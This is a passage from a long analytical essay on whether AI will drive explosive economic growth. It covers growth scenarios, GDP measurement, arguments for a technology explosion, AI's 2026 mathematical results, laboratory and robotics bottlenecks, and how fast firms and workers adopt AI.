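- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

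The second assumption is another form of the weak-links objection. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may spend what they save on restaurant meals and nursing care, where productivity hardly rises. The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's model of a growing AI workforce reaches 30% growth without any technological progress. The assumptions also tend to be true or false together, since AI that could do all research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. A long list of assumptions therefore makes double-digit growth look somewhat less likely than it is, though the first two alone are hard to satisfy.

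Moll has bet that American output per person won't rise by 15% or more in any year up to 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling interprets the odds as four to one against such a year. At those odds, betting on 15% growth makes sense only for someone who gives it more than a 20% chance. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, as does Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

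Some sceptics expect much less than 4%. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that these sectors make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by 20%. The rise would be smaller, about 11%, if workers did not move between sectors and the elasticity of substitution between these sectors' output and the rest of the economy's were one half. The argument's weakness is the 20% share, because office, sales, professional and management jobs employ 62% of American workers, and AI can already help with at least some of the work in many of those jobs.

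### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's economists have modelled a wide range of outcomes. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of one half and vary how much work AI can do by 2030, how often people use it for that work and how much it helps. Multiplying the first two gives the share of tasks that AI does. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports shares of 4%, 12% and nearly a third.

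| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the growth that Amodei has talked about. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that this scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI and very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities. Some economists who reviewed their model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

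Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, presented the extreme scenario at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that he admitted the figure sounded far-fetched but said it followed from "the technology continuing to get better". In the model, the result also depends on how much people use the technology. If AI could do half of all work but people used it for only a fifth of that, it would do 10% of tasks, fewer than in the substantial scenario.

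Growth of 15% also couldn't last long on these assumptions. The model covers only cognitive work, which accounts for about 37% of the economy's costs (62% of a labour share of 60%). With everything else fixed, even infinite productivity in that work would raise output to at most 1.6 times its original level. The extreme scenario reaches 1.32 times by 2030, so growth of 15% could continue for only about another year and a half. Extra capital and workers changing occupation would raise the limit, but a new regime would probably need machines that do physical work too. Elon Musk also ties 15% growth to the mass production of humanoid robots, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*.

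In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI-driven research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take years to accumulate. They call this a probable lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Several reviewers also thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technology. Leaving out this feedback may not matter much over four years, but it could determine the outcome over 20.

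### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, can grow slowly while technology changes very fast, because statisticians weight each good by how much people spend on it. When something becomes extremely cheap, people often spend less on it in total, so further improvements to it add less to GDP growth.

Suppose half of all spending initially goes on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. AI's output doubles every year, while output of everything else stays the same. GDP grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. By the fifth year it grows by only 3%, although AI's output is still doubling.

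New products make growth even harder to measure. A new medicine may be worth far more to patients than they pay for it, and the ordinary growth figures capture little of that difference. Products that don't exist yet have no price to compare with, so it is unclear how much a sudden flood of them would add to measured growth. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can't determine from economic theory alone whether full automation would raise GDP growth when new goods keep arriving. GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, such as using AI to plan a holiday or help a child with homework.

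A new technological regime could therefore begin without GDP growing by 30% a year. If AI cured most diseases within a decade and the treatments were sold cheaply, life would change enormously, but growth might rise by only a few percentage points. Moll and Imas also accept that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits. Slow GDP growth would still mean that many of the things people want had not become more plentiful, but it would be better evidence against explosive economic growth than against rapid technological change.

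### The assumption that separates the camps

The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists take far more seriously than AI researchers do. That is mostly right, but the two camps could agree on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and still predict very different growth rates. With an elasticity of one half, and no extra workers for the tasks that aren't automated, automating 50% of tasks over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, while automating 90% over ten years adds about 26. If machines do every task, weak links no longer limit growth, whatever the elasticity.

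The camps therefore differ most on how soon they expect machines to do nearly everything, including physical work and work that customers now want people to do. Insiders who predict 30% growth generally assume this will happen within a decade or so. Moll and Imas think parts of the economy will take longer to automate. Jones and Tonetti allow automation to speed up, but they start from a historical pace.

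Economists who use the same method can also disagree because of such assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 forecasts made with the same formula. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 0.7. The difference comes from what they assumed about AI, such as how much of the economy it would affect.

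Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about how the world usually changes. Someone who starts from 150 years of 2% growth needs strong evidence to expect 30%, while someone who reasons from the growth equations needs to be shown why people would remain essential once machines can do their work. Evidence that could persuade both would have to come from outside software and mathematics, in the laboratories, factories and hospitals where the weak links are supposed to be.

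## Whether gains in mathematics and code carry over to science and industry

A new technological regime would need new medicines, materials and machines as well as better software. AI made its most striking advances of 2026 in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Most work in science and industry can't be checked this way, and much of it has to wait for laboratories and factories.

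### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If progress had been ten times as fast from 1925 onward, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929, and the Manhattan Project would have taken three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima.

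Their argument starts with the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in early 2025 that the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability fell by a factor of ten each year, while the computing power available to run it grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies to run each year.

Such growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share of it. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. The total is about 129 after one year and about 733 after two, with most of the latter coming from AI.

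MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is the ratio of 2,400% a year to 4%. Comparing doubling times (2.6 months and 18 years) gives a ratio of about 80. Their estimate of a tenfold fall in running costs may also be too high. Research they cite suggests that ten times as much effective training compute makes a model of fixed ability only about three times cheaper to run, which would reduce the 25-fold annual growth in AI effort to about eightfold. But the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in under three years.

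They then consider the decade after AI's research effort catches up with that of all human researchers. The table shows growth per year.

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running AI | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

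They calculate technological progress from research effort, using the same kind of equation that economists apply to algorithms. The growth rate of technology is proportional to *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4, where *S* is research effort and *A* here is the level of technology. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year (4% × 0.75 / 2.4).

Technology would improve ten times as fast with about 21.5 times the research effort (10^(1/0.75)), because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. To keep up that pace, effort must grow 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, so fitting a century of progress into a decade requires roughly 620 times today's effort by the end. In the conservative case, effort reaches ten million times today's level, enough for about three centuries of progress. MacAskill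 and Moorhouse call such rapid progress a technology explosion.

The margin is so large that even halving the number of doublings in the conservative case would leave enough effort. The argument depends much more on the assumptions that AI can do every kind of thinking that researchers do and that a shortage of thinking is what holds research back.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI system could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms can keep accelerating while growth in output does not.

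Suppose the feedback through narrow capabilities has a strength of 1.2, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 15%. Broad capabilities would accelerate too if a 1% gain in efficiency always improved them by the same percentage. But if that percentage shrank by 19% with each doubling (2^−0.3), broad capabilities would improve 7% more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93), even though efficiency was growing faster.

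AI's gains in mathematics and code might help less in practical work, which lacks good training data. Cunningham and colleagues note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so AI may be able to improve algorithms well before it can do most other work. They admit that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification, since faster progress in easily checked work would affect the economy somewhat and might eventually spread to other tasks.

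### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of what extra thinking can do because it needs no laboratory. In the second half of 2026, AI produced or helped produce a series of major mathematical results.

| Result | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September | Mathematicians think it correct, but the computer-checked proof differs from the written one |
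| 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | 6 October | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 the next day |
| OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with Claude | 20 November | Outside specialists confirmed every step by computer |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | 20 November | No outside check reported in the first days |

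The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that most of the published results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Most of the problems therefore led to no published result, but trying them took little computing. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the withdrawals followed a sign error in one paper that also affected two others.

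Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language in which software can check each step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a Lean version. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Days after the two November announcements, nobody outside the teams had reported making that check for either proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

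A proof's written argument can also differ from its code. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

AI is also speeding up proof checking. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November the company said the job took 30 hours. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a startup, Axiom Math, translated a proof spanning tens of thousands of pages and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

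People's understanding is growing much more slowly. One of the October papers claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate but that, a day after the release, apparently nobody had understood it or almost any of the others. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. This slows progress only where people have to build on the results, because AI systems that can use one another's theorems need not wait for people to understand them.

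A remark by Edward Witten about the Yang–Mills proof supports MacAskill and Moorhouse. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed unsolved mainly because too few capable people worked on it, and AI can supply more of that kind of work.

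But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that Witten also expects the proof to make little difference to how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. Mathematicians had likewise assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Some results could matter more in practice. For instance, OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis reopens the question of how quickly computers can do certain tasks. So far, though, the results are much stronger evidence that AI can do mathematical research than that it benefits other sciences.

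### Does skill in a few fields become skill in all?

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the growth modes, objected in November 2026 that AI that is brilliant at mathematics and programming may not be good at other work. He argues that a country could do well by giving its most important jobs to its best mathematics students, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. But he says it would not get rich by training mainly mathematicians and selling their advice abroad, because the world buys little mathematical advice and mathematical skill is of too little use in other trades.

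The disagreement is about whether intelligence consists mostly of a few general methods of learning or of many separate skills. An AI that mastered a few general methods could soon learn almost any job, whereas developers would have to build up each kind of separate skill. Hanson favors the second view. He thinks cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware for using the same human inheritance of skills, so even very rapid gains in AI's mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy.

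He points out that AI has made little headway in most other jobs, and that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. The evidence on pay is weak, because coding agents have been very useful for only about a year and many firms set pay and hiring once a year. AI could also raise software output while reducing demand for programmers, in which case their pay might fall.

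However, general ability has improved before. GPT-2 produced grammatical but mostly meaningless text. GPT-4, with between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute, could answer hard questions about science, law, history and programming, and developers did not have to build a separate system for each subject. This is good evidence that training can improve many skills together.

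However, both models learned mainly by predicting text on every subject. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code comes from practice on problems with checkable answers, and how far such training carries over is less clear. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

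MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems that do research to be expert in many fields and carry ideas from one to another. They also say an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years studying one area of mathematics. Such study is easy to arrange where the AI can generate problems and check its own answers, but much harder in a field where nobody has recorded what skilled people know. The best test of Hanson's view would be to see whether a model that gets better at mathematics then needs fewer examples to learn an unrelated job.

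### How much laboratories hold research back

Even AI that could do all of a scientist's thinking would need experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a 70% weight in research, in line with labour's share of American research spending, and giving physical work and equipment the other 30%. If the physical part did not grow at all, fitting a century of progress into a decade would take roughly 7,000 times as much thinking as today, instead of 620 times. They round this up to 10,000, which is still far below the ten million in their conservative case.

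This calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If it can't, laboratories limit progress. With the same 70% share but an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited thinking alone raises total research effort only 3.3-fold, and technology improves at most 2.5 times as fast (3.3^0.75). To fit a century of progress into a decade, laboratories would then have to do about 190 times as much useful work by the end of the decade (620 / 3.3), even with unlimited thinking.

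MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why laboratories could do far more. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. People could move into laboratory work under AI's direction, and robots could take over later. If better design made each experiment ten times as informative, laboratories would need to run 19 times as many experiments to achieve the 190-fold increase. Building the capacity for that in ten years would be hard but conceivable.

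Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and a protein's structure is only part of what a drug designer needs to know. Simulation works best where scientists already have good data or reliable equations, and they don't have these for every side effect a new drug might have.

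They also argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, they say, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might supply a century's worth of advances. That may be true of the number of ideas, but even a century's worth of new theorems would not lower the cost of building houses.

### Trials that take years

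More laboratories do not make a single experiment finish sooner. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI designed it instantly, patients would get it after eight years instead of ten. Running ten times as many trials at once would eventually bring ten times as many drugs a year, but the first would still take eight years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fixed lags could postpone a technology explosion by a few years, but say the lags would not prevent it. That is right for experiments that can all start at once. It is less convincing where each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because the lag then repeats with each round. If each round takes two years, only five fit in a decade, however many laboratories there are.

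For this harder case, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a calculation they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In it, progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because adding more of them uses up the work that can be done in parallel. A ten million-fold increase in effort would then raise the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, which is still 13 times as fast. But the calculation leaves out that ideas get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once this is included, a century of progress in a decade no longer clearly follows.

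Some delays come from rules. The US drug regulator held its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, apparently partly because such meetings need 15 days' public notice. Governments can shorten such delays, but they can't find out in a month whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots replace nearly all human labour in mines, factories and power plants, and then build more of these facilities. The two authors measure the explosion by physical production because GDP can understate it.

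| Basis of the estimate | Time to double | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that can copy themselves in two years, with three-quarters of them doing so | 2.5 years | 32% |
| Robots that earn back their own cost, with all earnings reinvested | 6 months | 300% |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | under a week | – |

The second row assumes a $100,000 robot that replaces workers earning $50,000 a year. Since it can work almost around the clock, it works about five times a worker's hours and earns $250,000 a year, less $25,000 in running costs. The payback time depends heavily on how much useful work the robot does per hour. If it did only a quarter as much as a person, it would earn $62,500 a year before running costs and take 2.7 years to pay for itself. Its earnings would also fall as more robots competed for the same work. The fruit flies show that physics allows very fast copying,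 but they are weak evidence of what industry could achieve, because industry needs mines and planning permission.

Robots were far from this level when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. They judged that the best were about as dexterous in general use as an extremely drunk person, and makers produced perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Cost looks like the easier problem. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total ever produced. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in the total produced would cut their price by 97.5%, from $100,000 to about $2,500.

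Controlling robots is the harder problem, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better AI to solve it. Hanson's question applies here too, because skill at proofs may not help a robot handle a wet cable. Practice in simulation could give robots something like the automatic checking that mathematics has, but Hanson sees only limited gains from such practice so far.

Materials could also slow the expansion. Using solar power to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper with present designs, three times the known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that miners could extract copper from poorer ores and that engineers would find ways to use less of it.

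People would have to help build the first capable robots, so the expansion would start gradually. An automated industry that began at a thousandth the size of today's industry would need ten doublings to match it. That would take about 25 years at the slower of the two industrial rates in the table and five at the faster one. Even the slower rate is above the threshold for explosive growth, but for most of those 25 years the automated part would be too small to affect overall economic growth much.

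## How fast capable AI is put to use

AI raises output only when people and firms use it, so the fourth premise of the case for a new regime is that they will put it to use quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, have made the best-known argument against this premise. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect the economic effects to take decades.

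### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will change the economy as electricity and the internet did, in four stages that each have their own speed limit. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant. The table's examples come from Narayanan's slides for the paper.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
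|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Limited computing power, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps | Learning a new tool and changing habits |
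| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms adapt | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising work, changing regulations |

Benchmarks mainly measure the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests legal knowledge. But a law firm also needs help with filings and strategy, which are hard to test because they have no single correct answer.

Products often have to improve through use, and this can be slow when mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much driving each new version could do.

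Testing doesn't catch every mistake. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal defendants. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, which they attribute largely to safety concerns. The use of old methods is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it seems, because newer methods may add little when predicting what one person will do. They themselves think chance limits how well anyone can forecast many events.

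### Forty years of electric factories

Their main precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882, but the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear. By David's account, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and took about another two decades to reach half.

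A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, with belts running from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. Owners gained more when each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Firms had to experiment to find the factory layouts and the ways of supervising, hiring and training workers that this required.

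If AI took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its main benefits would appear in the early 2060s. But one precedent isn't enough to predict a date, and some of the delay came from replacing old buildings and machinery, which AI users mostly don't have to do. The time it took to reorganise work is the better comparison. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades.

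National figures can hide rapid local change. A 2024 study of electrification by Fiszbein and colleagues and a 2005 study of computer-controlled machines by Ann Bartel and colleagues provide evidence of quick, short-lived bursts of productivity once a technology is worth adopting.

Such bursts can happen even when overall growth is slow. Suppose every factory becomes 30% more productive soon after it converts. If conversions are spread over 30 years, productivity across the industry grows by about 0.9% a year. If they all happen within five years, it grows by 5.4% a year. AI might become useful in many jobs at nearly the same time, since one new model can improve at many tasks at once. But the economy would grow that fast only if firms also reorganised at the same time, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they would.

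### Clarifications and concessions

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) responds to readers who took disappointment with GPT-5 as support for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities rise rapidly, so they count neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough as evidence for or against their view. By that reasoning, AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 don't refute it. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025.

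They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost immediately, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. A better product can therefore remove some barriers very quickly, but others are harder to remove. Doctors, for example, remain liable for malpractice however well the product works. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

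Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on recursive self-improvement. In their 2025 guide, they claimed that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. They admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In July 2026, at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan made this condition part of his main argument. His *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

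Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI agents can do more by themselves. In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they agreed that the experiment was further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Someone still had to write those thousands of lines, and specifying a task is one of the jobs Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep.

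### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what counts as using AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.1–0.9%.

| Who | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | Any use of generative AI | 40% in August 2024 |
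| American working hours | Hours in which people used generative AI | 0.5–3.5% in August 2024 |
| American firms | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling up AI agents | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 |
| Companies in McKinsey's survey | Any effect on operating profit | 37% in 2026 |

The figures for American firms come from the US Census Bureau. Its earlier results aren't comparable because the survey question then covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and far fewer firms answered yes. If adoption followed an S-shaped curve through the two recent figures, half of firms would use AI by late 2029 and 90% by 2035. This projection rests on only two data points, and a firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses a chatbot or AI runs most of the business. Still, that pace would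 be much faster than the spread of electric motors and much slower than recent gains in AI capability.

The last two rows come from *The state of AI in 2026*, by the management consultancy McKinsey. It found that many more large companies were scaling up agents than a year earlier, but that the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had not risen. The electrification precedent predicts this for companies that have bought a technology but not yet reorganised around it. But profit is an imperfect measure of benefit. If every firm in an industry used AI to cut its costs, competition could force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

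People have taken up AI faster than firms have. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that compares this with the early growth of social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and of Netflix, which charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT then took about a year to reach 200 million users. Growth later sped up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. User numbers don't measure how much people use ChatGPT or what they use it for, but growth on that scale is hard to attribute only to curious early adopters.

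### More code than software

Programming is the best place to look for early effects on output, because developers have adopted AI faster than most workers. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases had risen by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

The weak-links formula gives a rough estimate of how far AI coding could increase software releases. If coding activity rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other tasks was one half, coding originally made up about 36% of the cost of a release. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56% unless developers also got faster at the other tasks, such as testing the software and deciding what to build. The limit would be higher if developers moved from coding to those tasks. The figures also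 leave out software that firms write for their own use, which may be where AI coding helps most.

The small effect on downloads suggests a different limit, since users have only so much time to try the additional programs developers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in law and scientific research, where competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither is closer to winning and the judge has twice as much to read.

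### The dispute over young workers

If AI were replacing people quickly, the effect should be visible in employment. Thompson points out that American unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026, and that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that, without supervision, AI can't yet do the whole of any job that existed in 2022.

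But employment can fall even if AI can't do a whole job. If AI does half of a translator's work and customers want no more translation than before, an agency needs half as many translators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that translators and copywriters had already lost many jobs.

The strongest evidence of a broader effect concerns people early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists who study payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in the first version of their study, a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

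Critics suspect other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The first version of the study controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, and the gap remained. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before it cuts junior accountants.

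The gap is also relative. If employment in less exposed work grew by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that exposed employment fell by about 11%. If less exposed employment grew by 23%, exposed employment wouldn't have fallen. Because the gap has widened, AI is a more plausible cause than a one-time shock in 2022. Even so, the effect covers one age group in some occupations, and employment in such a small part of the workforce can change a lot without much effect on national unemployment.

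### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Electrifying a factory meant buying motors and often rebuilding, whereas AI reaches most office workers through computers they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes one source of delay, but they think it has sped up diffusion only slightly. They argue that it mainly makes AI *feel* faster, because people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as it appears. They may be underestimating the effect for office work, where equipment would otherwise be a large expense. In factories, mines and construction, AI needs robots, so equipment still causes delays.

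AI could also help firms adopt it. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised recommendations for using pesticides. AI agents that could do most of this work would make it much cheaper to adapt AI to each firm. They could also interview employees and write down what they know but haven't recorded, if the employees cooperated. AI is much less likely to overcome legal and political obstacles than technical ones. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the harm from not modernising it is plain, and better software alone won't reform the institutions responsible.

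New firms might put AI to use before old ones adapt. A company that starts with AI doing most of the work has no old procedures to change, and if it can charge much less than its rivals, it will take their customers. Suppose such companies have 1% of a market, and their sales relative to those of older firms double every two years. They would outsell the older firms after about 13 years, or in under seven if the ratio doubled every year. This could happen quickly in software or advertising, but a quick change is less likely in hospitals, schools and electricity supply, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and public trust.

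These replies make a 40-year wait unlikely for work done entirely on computers. They are less convincing for the economy as a whole, because so much of it is physical or regulated work. Insiders can be very wrong about such work. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that someone now famous in Silicon Valley told him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within 18 months.

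### What slow adoption would not prevent

Slow adoption would hold back growth in output and give workers more time to adapt. It would slow research inside AI laboratories much less, where a few thousand employees can start using a new model as soon as it is ready. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while most firms were still learning to use earlier models.

*Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers could build AGI "in an ivory tower". That may work for mathematics and much of programming, because models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. For work that depends on unwritten knowledge, models may have to learn on the job, in one organisation after another. Privacy law or firms' reluctance to share data could then slow both the improvement of AI and its use. Slow adoption could also restrict research, because laboratories need paying customers to fund their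 computing power.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026 that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adapt to AI. They base their more hopeful view of misuse instead on the argument that society can strengthen its defences. Their original essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics.

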